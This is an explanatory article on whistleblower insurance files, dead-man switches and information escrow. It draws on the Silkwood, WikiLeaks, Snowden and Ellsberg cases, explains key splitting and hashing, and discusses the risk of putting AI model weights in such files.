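# Insurance files, dead-man switches and escrow as protection for whistleblowers

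## What is whistleblower insurance?

Whistleblower insurance is an informal name for arrangements in which a reporter leaves sealed material with someone else, who is to release it if a stated event happens. A reporter here is anyone who discloses, or is considering disclosing, wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. The event is often harm to the reporter, such as death or arrest, but it can be milder, such as a second person making the same complaint. There is no insurer and no payout. The name reflects the hope that people will leave the reporter alone if an attack would lead to the material's release.

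The problem is older than computers. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory technician at Kerr-McGee's plant in Crescent, Oklahoma, which made plutonium fuel rods for a government test reactor. In September 1974 she and other union representatives took complaints about the plant to the Atomic Energy Commission, then the federal nuclear regulator. On 13 November she was driving to meet a union official and a New York Times journalist when her car left the road and she died. Her union said that she had been carrying papers on safety hazards and falsified quality records, and that some of them disappeared after the crash. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the official investigations in 1975. Nuclear inspectors told its staff that the car's contents, including some papers on health and safety at the plant, had gone to Silkwood's boyfriend. The union maintained that the set was incomplete.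 GAO left that dispute to the FBI, and the missing papers never turned up.

The cause of the crash is also disputed. The highway patrol and the Justice Department called it an accident, while the union alleged that another vehicle had pushed her off the road. In The New York Review of Books, a sceptical review of a book on the case points out that her charges were already on record with the union and the regulator, so it is hard to see what anyone stood to gain by stopping her. Whistleblower insurance relies on the same reasoning, that silencing the person who collected the evidence achieves little once others have it.

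After Silkwood's death, investigators fully or partly substantiated 20 of the 39 complaints she had filed. Three of those involved breaches of the plant's licence requirements. A government task force concluded that the union's allegations about quality control were unsubstantiated, although one analyst admitted touching up photographic negatives of weld samples with a felt-tip pen to hide what he described as darkroom flaws. The journalist expected Silkwood's papers to be about faulty welds, but no second copy surfaced, so nobody can say whether they would have changed the task force's finding.

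An employee today who has evidence of a danger and fears dismissal, a lawsuit, prison or worse faces the same problem. If the only copy is in a work account or in the employee's bag, it can be lost when the employee is locked out or arrested.

### The parts of an arrangement

Five parts are enough to describe any of these designs. The payload is the sealed material, and the key is whatever opens the seal. A custodian holds the payload, the key, or part of the key. The trigger is the event that causes release, and the recipient is whoever can then read the payload.

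The SafeBox Network, which the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories runs for journalists under threat, is a working example. Forbidden Stories' *What is the SafeBox Network?* puts its membership at more than a hundred journalists and newsrooms. The payload is a member's unfinished investigation, with instructions for continuing it. Forbidden Stories is the custodian and can open the material. According to Forbidden Stories' *SafeBox Network*, staff tell the journalist if anything essential is missing and then leave the material alone. The triggers in the *SafeBox Network Charter* are killing, kidnapping and imprisonment. The recipients are partner newsrooms, which finish the investigation and publish it.

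An **insurance file** is an encrypted archive that its owner distributes in advance, with the key to be released if the owner comes to harm. WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents, and Edward Snowden, who took files from the US National Security Agency, both used the method. In the simplest version that Quartz's *How Edward Snowden's encrypted insurance file might work* describes, one person keeps the archive and another keeps the key, so the protection depends on the key holder being trustworthy.

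A **dead-man switch** acts when a person stops giving a regular signal. The name comes from machinery, such as a train handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a website, Just In Case I Die, that presumed a user was dead and sent their stored email unless they logged in to stop it. A train that brakes by mistake can start again, but nobody can undo what a reporter's switch publishes. A forgotten password or a fortnight in hospital would trigger that switch just as a murder would.

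In an **information escrow**, a third party holds information and passes it on only when agreed conditions are met. Software makers, for example, routinely deposit source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the maker goes bankrupt. The agent needs to be trustworthy but has little discretion about when to release the information, and Ayres and Unkovic call the job "largely ministerial". They also cite a 1998 patent application by John Ogilvie for an escrow that a potential whistleblower might use, in which a scattered network of agents stays silent until a condition occurs.

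An **allegation escrow** is an information escrow that releases a report only when enough other reports match it. Ayres and Unkovic proposed it mainly for sexual harassment, where victims are often reluctant to be the first to complain.

| Arrangement | Payload | Custodian | Key | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance file | Encrypted archive | Everyone who has taken a copy | Held back by the owner or a few trusted people | Harm to the owner | Anyone with both a copy and the key |
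| Dead-man switch | Stored message, file or key | An online service, or a friend | Usually with the same custodian | Missed check-ins | People the owner has named |
| Information escrow | Any deposit | An agreed third party | With the custodian, or split among several | Any condition agreed in advance | Whoever the agreement names |
| Allegation escrow | A report about a particular person or organisation | An independent intermediary | With the intermediary | Enough matching reports | An authority able to investigate |

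These terms overlap. A dead-man switch can trigger the release of an insurance file, and an escrow agent can hold the file's key. Asking about the five parts is usually more informative than asking which label fits.

### Three aims that pull apart

People set up these arrangements to deter retaliation, to make sure that evidence survives, or to let several witnesses come forward at once. People often conflate these aims, though a design that serves one may do nothing for another.

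The owner of a file hopes for different outcomes depending on whether its purpose is deterrence or survival. Ayres and Unkovic describe a Denver addiction clinic where a patient, such as a physician, could write a confession to the medical licensing board, which the clinic would send if a random test found cocaine. The letter served as a threat, and the patient hoped it would never be sent. A judge who gives an archive papers to be opened after the judge's death wants them to be read eventually. A reporter with an insurance file may want both to deter the other side and to ensure that the material comes out, but these aims conflict. If the material will come out anyway, the other side gains little by holding back, and once it is out, the reporter can no longer threaten to release it.

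Journalists continued Rafael Moreno's work after his murder, but sharing it with them had not protected him. Moreno investigated corruption in the Colombian region of Córdoba. *Assassination of Rafael Moreno* (Dupont de Dinechin, 2023) relates that he began sharing his latest investigation with the SafeBox team on 7 October 2022, after months of threats. Nine days later, a gunman shot him dead as he was closing his bar and grill. Thirty journalists continued his work, using documents and instructions he had left, his email inbox, public contracts and their own interviews. *You can kill me, but you won’t silence me* (Richard, 2023) reports that 32 outlets were publishing the results six months after the murder.

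The deposit preserved the evidence, but Moreno was still killed and the people around him remained in danger. According to OCCRP's *New Evidence Validates Findings of Murdered Colombian Journalist*, police had arrested no suspects a year later, and gunmen had by then killed the son of a journalist who had worked with him. The case is still weak evidence against deterrence, because a threat can only deter people who know about it. The deposit was only days old when Moreno was killed, and nobody knows whether the killers had heard of it.

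Forbidden Stories therefore lets members choose whether to announce that they have made a deposit. Its *DIRECTORY* lists those who have, so that anyone can check the claim, and notes that others prefer to stay unlisted. An unlisted member's work is as safe as a listed member's, but an attacker who doesn't know about the deposit has no reason to hesitate because of it. Announcing an empty insurance file might deter an attack for a while, but it would preserve no evidence.

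A reliable trigger can put the whistleblower in more danger. When Snowden's arrangement became public, Schneier (2013) objected in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* that, in Snowden's position, he would worry more about someone killing him to get the documents released than about someone killing him to keep them secret. The more reliable the trigger, the stronger the motive to kill for anyone who wants the documents released.

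An allegation escrow has a different purpose, which is to bring witnesses forward together. It keeps each report confidential until another report matches it, so it deters nobody in the meantime. If no second witness appears, the report can stay sealed indefinitely. An escrow therefore suits a person whose main fear is standing alone, but it would be a poor choice for someone in Silkwood's position if she were the only one with the papers, unless she also kept the right to report directly.

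### Encryption, keys and fingerprints

Encryption turns a file into what looks like random data, and a key, which is in effect a very long number, turns it back. If the cipher is modern and sound and the key is properly random, an outsider's only practical options are to steal the key or guess it. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any computer to try. Thousands of strangers can therefore hold copies of the archive and learn little beyond its size, as long as the key stays secret.

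If the key to an encrypted archive leaks, anyone who has it can open every copy encrypted with it, including copies the owner never knew about. A new key protects only copies made later. Once strangers have downloaded the archive, they hold uncontrolled copies, meaning copies, encrypted or not, that the owner can no longer find, delete or keep closed.

Someone also has to look after the key, and a single keeper may lose it or give it up under pressure. Threshold secret sharing splits the key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing about it. With five custodians and a threshold of three, the others can still open the archive if two die or refuse, and two who conspire learn nothing about the key. With a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian holds a different point elsewhere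 on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. The scheme does not oblige custodians to act when the trigger comes, or prevent *k* of them from opening the archive early.

A hash function computes a short string, called a fingerprint, from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint except by guessing the file's contents.

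A reporter can make a commitment by publishing the fingerprint, or hash, of a memo today and keeping the memo private. If the memo comes out in three years, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that this exact text existed on the earlier date. If the document is short or predictable, the reporter needs to add some random text before hashing it, or an outsider could hash likely versions until one matched. A commitment cannot show that the memo is true, and the memo cannot be recovered from it, so somebody still has to keep the document.

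### Why AI developers are a hard case

Silkwood's papers were about a plant that handled plutonium, but a stranger who found them by the roadside, or a reporter who copied them, would not have obtained any plutonium. Some information about the plant was still sensitive, and GAO's report left out the figures for nuclear material that Kerr-McGee could not account for because the National Security Council was still considering whether such numbers should be public.

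Some files at a developer, a company that builds advanced AI models, may themselves be dangerous. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's monitoring and for purposes the developer would refuse. Staff may also have access to hazardous findings, which are technical results that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a working attack method. If an employee wants to show that a model can produce such a method, the most convincing evidence may be the method itself.

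Putting model weights or an attack method in an insurance file changes who bears the risk. When a file documents fraud, a mistaken release mostly hurts the organisation and the people named in it. Releasing weights or an attack method could harm members of the public who had no part in the dispute, and a missed check-in would be enough to trigger the release. Encryption only postpones the problem, since the key would have to stay secret for as long as the contents remained dangerous. There is also a bad incentive if a threat's force comes from the damage a release would do, because the most frightening payload then looks like the best protection.

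Much of the evidence a whistleblower needs is less dangerous than model weights or hazardous findings. A dated warning, the names of the people who received it and a record of what they decided may establish that managers knew of a risk without explaining how to exploit it. It is less clear whether such evidence is enough to protect anyone, because the three aims work so differently. The question is whether any design could protect a person who reports a danger at an AI developer without creating an uncontrolled copy of model weights or hazardous findings.

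## What did WikiLeaks and Snowden do, and did it protect them?

WikiLeaks posted an encrypted file called "insurance" in late July 2010. It had just published about 76,000 US military reports on the war in Afghanistan, and its founder and editor, Julian Assange, was withholding another 15,000 while staff checked them for the names of informers. The new file was 1.4 gigabytes, which *WikiLeaks posts huge encrypted file to Web* (Satter, 2010) reported was 20 times the size of the published batch.

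According to The Register's *Wikileaks publishes encrypted 'insurance' file*, WikiLeaks added the file without announcement to the page that held the Afghan reports, where anyone could download it. WikiLeaks had encrypted it with AES-256, a cipher the US government uses for some of its own secrets. According to Australian Book Review, WikiLeaks also copied the file to dozens of USB sticks and mailed them with a covering letter to supporters around the world. After that, taking the website down would not have destroyed the archive.

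### The WikiLeaks files

On 3 August the broadcaster Amy Goodman read Assange a passage from the technology site CNET suggesting that the file was meant to ward off legal pressure or something worse, and asked him to explain it. In Democracy Now!'s transcript, *Julian Assange Responds to Increasing US Government Attacks on WikiLeaks* (2010), he replies that it is better not to comment, then adds that in a similar situation it might be worth ensuring that "important parts of history do not disappear". He named no trigger and made no threat, and taken at face value his remark was about preserving evidence.

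People still had reasons to infer a threat. US officials had just questioned a WikiLeaks volunteer, Jacob Appelbaum, for about three hours at Newark airport and taken his phones. Chelsea Manning, the army intelligence analyst they suspected of being the source, was in custody. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands.

John Young, who ran the document archive Cryptome, guessed that the file held the 15,000 withheld reports. The Register thought they would make poor insurance, since Assange had already promised to publish them after vetting and The Sunday Times had based a story on them. If Young was right, the people with most to fear from a release were the Afghan informers whom the vetting was meant to protect. AFP's *Mysterious 'insurance file' posted on WikiLeaks* (2010) reported Wired's guess that the file held more, including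 Iraq war logs and 260,000 State Department cables.

WikiLeaks had material of that kind by then. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), Assange accepted that Manning had downloaded some 400,000 reports on Iraq and more than 250,000 cables between January and May 2010 and had sent such files to him. WikiLeaks could therefore have put any of this in the July file, but nobody outside the organisation knows whether it did.

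Outsiders could see little more than the file's size, so they couldn't tell whether it held diplomatic cables or random noise. The cryptographer Paul Kocher, quoted in the Taipei Times, asked whether the file was a bluff or "something more substantial". Officials would have needed other reasons to take it seriously. In the same article, a State Department spokesman acknowledged that the government suspected WikiLeaks of holding at least some of its cables.

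Assange was more definite on 3 December 2010, a few days after WikiLeaks and its newspaper partners began publishing the cables. Truthdig's *Julian Assange Has a Backup Plan* reprints an exchange in which a Guardian reader asked him what would happen to the material if somebody took WikiLeaks out. Assange answered that more than 100,000 people had the cable archive in encrypted form, along with significant material from the United States and other countries. WL Central's *The Guardian* (2010) gives his words as: "If something happens to us, the key parts will be released automatically." He did not name the insurance file, though it is the obvious candidate.

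That answer describes a dead-man switch, or something close to one, but leaves out most of what an opponent would need to know. "Something" could mean a murder, an arrest or a seized server, and Assange did not explain who or what would carry out the automatic release. He added that several news organisations already had the cables, so the survival of the cables no longer depended on the encrypted copies.

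Four days later British police arrested him on a Swedish warrant, and no key was released. Perhaps an arrest on unrelated allegations didn't count as "something", or the release was less automatic than he had made it sound.

WikiLeaks kept posting insurance files, and they grew. In a tweet on 16 August 2013, reproduced by Legal Insurrection, it asked supporters to copy three files of 3.6, 49 and 349 gigabytes. Together they total about 400 gigabytes, nearly 290 times the size of the 2010 file. Common Dreams' *WikiLeaks Posts Encrypted Data Insurance Against Govt Threat* (2013) reported speculation that files so large must contain something serious, and some followers connected them with Snowden. But size is weak evidence, because anyone can pad an archive. WikiLeaks posted another insurance file in June 2016. Lucas (2016) explained in an insurance trade magazine article, *The lowdown on the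 WikiLeaks insurance file*, that WikiLeaks itself held the key.

WikiLeaks has sometimes distributed encrypted material and published the key later. But no working key to the 2010, 2013 or 2016 insurance files appears to have become public, and their contents remain unknown.

If the 2010 file held Manning's material, WikiLeaks soon removed most of the threat by publishing that material itself. It released the Iraq reports in 2010 and the Guantánamo files in 2011. The unredacted cables came out in September 2011, after the password to a separate archive had leaked.

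When Assange settled with the US government in 2024, he had to do everything within his control to have unpublished US material returned or destroyed. Lauria (2024), in *Assange Agreed to Destroy Unpublished Classified Material*, quotes the clause and takes it to cover all such material still in WikiLeaks' possession, while emptywheel's *The Damaging Precedent of the Julian Assange Espionage Guilty Plea* (2024) reads it more narrowly. On either reading, the clause covers only what Assange, WikiLeaks and its affiliates control, so it doesn't apply to an insurance file on a supporter's USB stick. That file is useless if WikiLeaks has destroyed every copy of the key, but someone could still open it if one copy survives, and the supporter can't tell which is the case.

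### Snowden's reported arrangement

Snowden said little in public about insurance. In June 2013 he wrote that the US government could not cover up his disclosures by "jailing or murdering me", as quoted by Quartz. The details came from Glenn Greenwald, the Guardian journalist who first published some of his documents.

Greenwald told the Daily Beast on 25 June that Snowden had taken "extreme precautions" to put the archives in the hands of many people around the world. Those people could not read the encrypted files because they had no passwords. Boing Boing's *Snowden's got an encrypted insurance file* quotes the rest of the account, which says Snowden had arranged for them to get access to everything if anything happened to him. Greenwald said at the time that the purpose was to make sure the stories came out.

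By mid-July Greenwald was describing the arrangement more as a deterrent. Poynter (2013) reports that he told the Argentine newspaper La Nación that it was Snowden's "insurance policy", and that the US government should be on its knees every day praying that nothing happened to him. The remarks caused an outcry. Greenwald then told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Moscow Times' *Snowden Has Blueprints to NSA, Journalist Says* (2013), that media descriptions had been "overly simplistic" and that the arrangement was "more nuanced" than a release triggered by Snowden's death. He didn't explain the nuance, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden revelations*, he called the arrangement a way to ensure that nobody had an incentive to kill Snowden.

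Greenwald, the main source for the claim that Snowden had a dead-man switch, was relying on what Snowden had told him. In a reply to his critics, republished by Common Dreams (2013), Greenwald wrote that he had no access to the "insurance" documents and no role in "whatever dead man switch he's arranged", but that Snowden had "strongly implied" that one existed. He rejected the charge that passing this on amounted to blackmail.

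Snowden had written to Gordon Humphrey, a former US senator, that nobody could get the secrets out of him even by torture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden says data can't leak if he doesn't want it to* asked who could then open the files. If nobody could, his death would release nothing, but if somebody could, an intelligence service could go after that person instead.

Threshold secret sharing partly solves this. Boing Boing gives the example of a key split among ten people so that any three can recover it. Snowden could have kept no share, which would have made torturing him pointless, and no single friend could have opened the archive. But any three friends could have, and so could an intelligence service that found and coerced three of them. There is no evidence that Snowden did this. The example shows only that the two claims did not flatly contradict each other.

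In December 2013 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post, one of three journalists to whom Snowden had given documents, asked him in Moscow about a dead-man switch. Snowden grimaced and would not answer. He later wrote in an encrypted message that it sounded "more like a suicide switch" and would make no sense. Transcend's *Edward Snowden, after Months of NSA Revelations, Says His Mission's Accomplished* (2013) reprints Gellman's article describing the exchange. Snowden's confidants told Gellman that such a device would give anyone who wanted the documents a reason to kill him, the same objection that Schneier had raised in July. Gellman also doubted the reported switch because it would have published the documents in bulk, which Snowden had insisted to him and others that he did not want.

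The best-known example of a whistleblower's dead-man switch may never have existed in the form that people describe. Techdirt's *Ed Snowden* (2013) took the message as Snowden's explanation of why a switch would be stupid, which is the natural reading. But the denial is slightly evasive. He wrote that a switch would make no sense, but he didn't say that he had never arranged one, or whether other people held encrypted copies. Both accounts could be partly true if several people held sealed archives and some of them were to confer before deciding whether to open them. That would fit Greenwald's phrase "more nuanced", but it is a guess.

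His motives for the denial don't settle the question either. He would have had little reason to disown the threat in a major newspaper if he was relying on it, but good reason to if he had come to fear that it made him a target.

Snowden preserved his evidence by a more ordinary method, giving documents to three journalists before the US government knew who he was. By December, newspapers had published hundreds of revelations. He told Gellman that he had already won "as soon as the journalists were able to work". The journalists could read the documents, and he had asked them to judge each one and withhold any whose publication would do needless harm. Their work did not depend on anything happening to him.

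### What happened to the two men

The Justice Department had charged Snowden with espionage and theft of government property before Greenwald spoke to the Daily Beast, so the charges aren't evidence that the reported switch failed to deter a prosecution. But the US government kept pursuing him afterwards. Greenwald complained in July that it had pressed allies to close their airspace to any plane that might be carrying Snowden, even one with a head of state on board.

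Russia gave Snowden temporary asylum on 1 August 2013 and citizenship in September 2022, with the American charges still outstanding. Russia's refusal to hand him over is enough to explain why he has stayed out of an American prison, without any encrypted archive. By his own account, he did not take the files to Russia. He showed Gellman a laptop and said that its hard drive was blank.

One episode does look a little like leverage. Rick Ledgett, the incoming deputy director of the National Security Agency, said on television in December 2013 that Snowden might have taken as many as 1.7 million documents. He added that he would favour trying to negotiate an amnesty in return for assurances that the rest of the data could be secured. Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, later dismissed the idea. Ledgett was interested in the unpublished documents that the government could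 not account for, and they would have had the same value to him if nobody had ever mentioned a dead-man switch.

Assange fared worse. He took refuge in the Ecuadorian embassy in London in 2012 and stayed for nearly seven years. US prosecutors first indicted him in March 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced*. On 11 April 2019 Ecuador ended his asylum and British police arrested him. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2019) reported that a court convicted him of breaching his bail the same day. The police also had a US extradition warrant.

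He spent the next 62 months in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London, while he fought extradition. The British government signed an extradition order in June 2022. According to ABC News' *A look at Julian Assange*, two High Court judges gave him permission for a fresh appeal in spring 2024. Before it was heard, he made a deal. On 26 June 2024, in a US courtroom on the Pacific island of Saipan, he pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence documents. The offence carried up to ten years, and the judge sentenced him to time already served. He went home to Australia and may not enter the United States without permission. In September 2026 he posted "I'm back" on X with a photograph from Sydney, his first appearance there for more than two years, as IBTimes UK's *'I'm Back'* (2026) reported.

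In 2010 Assange promised a release if "something" happened. His indictment and five years in Belmarsh would seem to qualify, yet WikiLeaks appears to have released no key. In Snowden's case, Greenwald had narrowed the purpose to preventing a killing. Snowden has not been killed, which a believer in insurance files could count as a success.

### Why survival is weak evidence of deterrence

A leaker's survival doesn't prove that an insurance file worked. Officials may have considered killing the leaker and decided against it because they feared the archive's release, or they may never have considered it, and the public can't tell which.

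The survival of insured leakers may tell us little about whether insurance works. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a leaker without insurance has a 2% chance of being killed by the state, and that insurance, if it works, cuts this to zero. Two insured leakers then both survive with probability 0.98², or about 96%, if insurance is useless, and with certainty if it works. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that insurance works at 1/(1 + 0.98²), or about 51%, barely above the 50% they started with. If the risk without insurance were 50%, the same two survivals would raise the figure to 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80%.

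The argument therefore depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. Manning was the source of WikiLeaks' most famous material, and there are no reports that she had an insurance file, yet nobody killed her. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in August 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. One case can't establish how often leakers are attacked, but the United States has usually dealt with people who leak to the press by prosecuting them, which is legal, public and much less risky for the officials involved than killing them.

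Snowden had some reason to fear for his life. The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden denies that he's a Russian spy* reports that his Russian lawyer asked for better security in early 2014, after a news report in which unnamed US intelligence officials said they wanted him dead and discussed ways to kill him. Such remarks make an attempt on his life seem more likely, though anonymous talk falls far short of an operation. The timing also doesn't support the claim that his dead-man switch deterred an attack, because Snowden had disowned the switch a few weeks before.

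Worldwide fame and regular contact with lawyers and journalists also protected both men. An assassination in Moscow, or in an embassy in London, would have caused a diplomatic crisis with or without an encrypted file. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the archive from the effects of fame and location.

Prosecution is easier to judge because it leaves court records, and US prosecutors charged both Assange and Snowden. They took nearly eight years after July 2010 to indict Assange, but concern about press freedom, rather than his insurance file, may have caused the delay. Human Rights Watch warned in 2019 that the case could spread to standard practices of investigative reporting, and any prosecutor who shared that worry had reason to hesitate.

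Better evidence of deterrence would have to come from the people an archive was meant to deter, such as a memo or a former official's testimony that somebody gave up a plan because of it. The closest example in either story comes from Ecuador's foreign minister, José Valencia, who said in April 2019 that his government had recordings of Assange threatening the ambassador in London. Assange allegedly said that if Ecuador evicted him, he would press a button that would bring "devastating consequences". The Washington Examiner's *Assange arrest designed to avoid him pressing 'devastating' embassy panic button* (2019) reports Valencia's claim that officials arranged the arrest so that Assange could not reach the button.

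The claim comes from Ecuador's government, which was defending an unpopular decision, and Business Insider could not establish whether the button was a physical device or a figure of speech. If the account is accurate, Ecuador took the threat seriously enough to plan around it. The threat did not prevent Assange's eviction, and it gave Ecuador a reason to act without warning, because the button could protect him only while he was free to press it.

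## How have sealed archives escaped or been lost?

WikiLeaks' insurance files have stayed encrypted, but another of its encrypted archives became readable by accident in 2011. The release contained 251,287 US diplomatic cables with no names removed, according to Opinio Juris' *Former Media Partners Condemn Wikileaks* (2011). Forty years earlier, a storm destroyed papers that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, badly wanted people to read.

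### From a scrap of paper to the open internet

In the summer of 2010 David Leigh, the Guardian's investigations editor, asked Julian Assange for the complete set of cables. Assange offered him half, according to a passage in Leigh's book on WikiLeaks that WikiLeaks (2011) later reprinted in an editorial. Leigh insisted on having everything, and asked what would happen if Assange ended up in an orange jumpsuit on the way to Guantánamo before he could publish. Assange gave in and started the process that would let Leigh download an encrypted file. He wrote the passphrase on a scrap of paper but left out one word, which Leigh had to remember, so that anyone who seized the paper could not open the file.

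Leigh downloaded the file at home. The Guardian says WikiLeaks told it the file would be on the server for only a few hours. But Stöcker (2011) reports in *Leak at WikiLeaks*, a reconstruction for Der Spiegel, that Assange apparently left it there in a hidden sub-folder, where it seemed unlikely to be found. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, then WikiLeaks' German spokesman, took a large set of data off the server when he left the organisation, apparently without knowing that it included the cables.

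On 28 November 2010 the Guardian and four other publications began publishing cables from which they had removed sensitive names. Unknown attackers flooded WikiLeaks' website with traffic, and on 2 December the company that kept its web address working dropped it as a customer. Supporters responded with mirrors, which are copies of a site on other people's servers. They also shared WikiLeaks' published files over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Some of these copies contained the encrypted cables.

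Nobody has fully explained how the file got into some mirrors of the WikiLeaks site. Christian Grothoff, a network security specialist in Bern, testified for the defence at Assange's 2020 extradition hearing. According to Murray (2020), in *Your Man in the Public Gallery*, Grothoff said that mirrors made to WikiLeaks' instructions did not contain the file, but that a few made in other ways did. He and the defence barrister discussed how copying software might include a file that the site's directory didn't list. The prosecution called Grothoff biased because he had signed a letter asking President Trump to drop the case, but his evidence on the main sequence of events fits the account Stöcker had written nine years earlier.

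Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding published their book in February 2011. It described the scrap of paper and printed the passphrase, including the word Leigh had memorised. Anyone could then get both the file and the passphrase, but for more than six months hardly anyone knew that the passphrase opened the file.

That became public because Domscheit-Berg had fallen out with Assange and started a rival platform, OpenLeaks. Stöcker writes that people associated with OpenLeaks began talking about the hidden cables to show that Assange couldn't be trusted. Someone then told a journalist at Der Freitag, a German weekly and OpenLeaks partner, where to find the passphrase. On 25 August Der Freitag reported that it had opened the archive. It did not name the book, but The Berliner quotes its hint that readers could find the passphrase online.

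Within a week, on 31 August, the journalist Nigel Parry publicly connected the file with the book, and John Young's site Cryptome followed. A searchable copy of the cables went up elsewhere the same day. WikiLeaks published the full set on its own site on 2 September.

### Whose fault was it?

The Register's *All WikiLeaks' secret US cables are on BitTorrent in full* reported that WikiLeaks accused the Guardian of "gross negligence or malice". WikiLeaks also said the book broke a confidentiality agreement that the paper's editor had signed in July 2010. The Guardian called this nonsense. Its spokesperson, quoted in *WikiLeaks accuses Guardian over unredacted cables leak*, said the book didn't give the files' location and that WikiLeaks had said the passphrase would "expire and be deleted in a matter of hours". The paper added that WikiLeaks had raised no concern in the seven months since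 the book was published, and could have removed the files in that time.

The Guardian's defence rests on a misunderstanding of how file encryption works. The passphrase to an encrypted file never expires, because there is no server that checks each attempt and can start refusing the old passphrase, as there is with an email account. A download link can be temporary, and perhaps that is what Assange meant. The Register pointed out that removing the file in 2011 would have had no effect once it was on BitTorrent, and Computer Weekly's *WikiLeaks published unredacted cables after password was disclosed in book* reports Grothoff's evidence that WikiLeaks could not have changed the passphrase on the mirrored copies.

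WikiLeaks leaves its own part out of its account. If Stöcker is right, the file stayed on the server for months after Leigh had finished with it, and deleting it then would probably have prevented the whole affair. WikiLeaks said it kept quiet during August because any comment would have led people to the passphrase. That is a fair reason for avoiding public statements, but according to the Guardian's reply, printed in full by Boing Boing (2011), Assange spent two hours with the paper's editor on 4 August and never mentioned the problem. On 25 August WikiLeaks did contact the US embassy in London to ask whether the State Department had finished warning the informants named in the cables.

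WikiLeaks' former newspaper partners condemned its decision to publish everything on 2 September. Grothoff answered that nobody could have stopped the spread by then. He was probably right, but he also accepted that WikiLeaks had a large audience, and publishing there made the names easier to find.

### One mistake opens every copy

Nobody at WikiLeaks had triggered an insurance release. Schneier (2011), in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, at first wondered whether the archive was the insurance file of July 2010, then added a note that WikiLeaks said the two had different keys. A reader who tried the printed passphrase on the insurance file reported that it failed. The Guardian says that somebody put a version of the cable file on a file-sharing network on 7 December 2010, a few hours before British police arrested Assange. The timing suggests that this person may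 have meant it as a precaution, but the archive stayed shut for almost nine months after the arrest.

The encryption was not broken. Grothoff testified that an attacker could not have guessed such a long passphrase in any reasonable time. The archive was exposed because people lost track of the file. Leigh knew the passphrase but believed that the file had gone, while the people running mirrors had the file and didn't know it was there. Each of them could therefore do something that seemed harmless but couldn't be undone. The wording of the passphrase may also have contributed. It was a readable phrase describing the contents, and a commenter on Schneier's post thought that a journalist would naturally be tempted to quote it.

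### Ellsberg's lost papers

Ellsberg was a military analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. While copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, he also copied a probably larger set of papers on nuclear war planning. He described what became of them in his book *The Doomsday Machine* and in a 2017 interview, which NPR's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023) rebroadcast after his death. He thought the nuclear papers were more important, but he held them back so that the Vietnam history could have its effect first, and planned to release them after his trial.

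In the meantime Ellsberg gave the documents to his brother Harry, who buried them in his compost heap in a cardboard box inside a green garbage bag, according to the Concord Monitor. The FBI began poking around the heap, Ellsberg said, so Harry moved the box to a trash dump and hid it under an old iron stove to mark the spot. In the summer of 1971 Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump down the hill and over a road. Harry searched for about two years, at one point with a mechanical digger, and found many green garbage bags but no documents.

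Undark and The Nuclear Secrecy Blog tell the same story when discussing the book, but every version comes from Ellsberg and his family, so they don't independently confirm it. The government has since declassified some of the material, which makes it more credible that he once had such papers, but nobody can now check what was in the box.

Hiding the box well kept it from the FBI, but Ellsberg seems to have had only one set of its contents, whereas he had made several copies of the Pentagon Papers. He called the loss a very great disappointment that lasted 40 years.

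An encrypted archive can be lost even if 100,000 people have copies, because the copies are useless without the key. Giving the key to more people makes its loss less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years each keeper has a 20% chance of losing the key and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. Going from one keeper to three, each with the whole key, cuts the chance that every keeper loses it from 20% to 0.8% (0.2³), but raises the chance that at least one leaks it from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Splitting the key among keepers eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

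### How long does encryption last?

Nobody has announced opening the 2010 insurance file in sixteen years. This is only weak evidence that the file is still secure, since an intelligence agency that had opened it would have good reason to keep quiet. Cryptographers' knowledge of AES-256, the cipher WikiLeaks used, is a better guide to the file's security.

AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same key locks and unlocks the data. Public-key encryption locks data with a key that anybody may know and unlocks it with another that its owner keeps secret. Quantum computers would threaten the two kinds very differently. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which the US standards agency updated on 4 December 2026, names RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, both public-key methods, as the ones quantum computers could break. The estimates it cites for when a capable machine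 will exist range from 2030 to more than 30 years away.

The best known quantum attack on AES is far weaker. *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery* (Sarah D., 2024), a talk from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies it as Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among *N* in roughly √*N* steps. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸. At a millionth of a second per step, one machine would need about 10²⁵ years.

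Adding quantum computers speeds up the search less than proportionally, because each machine has to take its steps one after another. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* shows that dividing the search among 65,536 quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster. He estimates that breaking even the shorter-keyed AES-128 within ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel.

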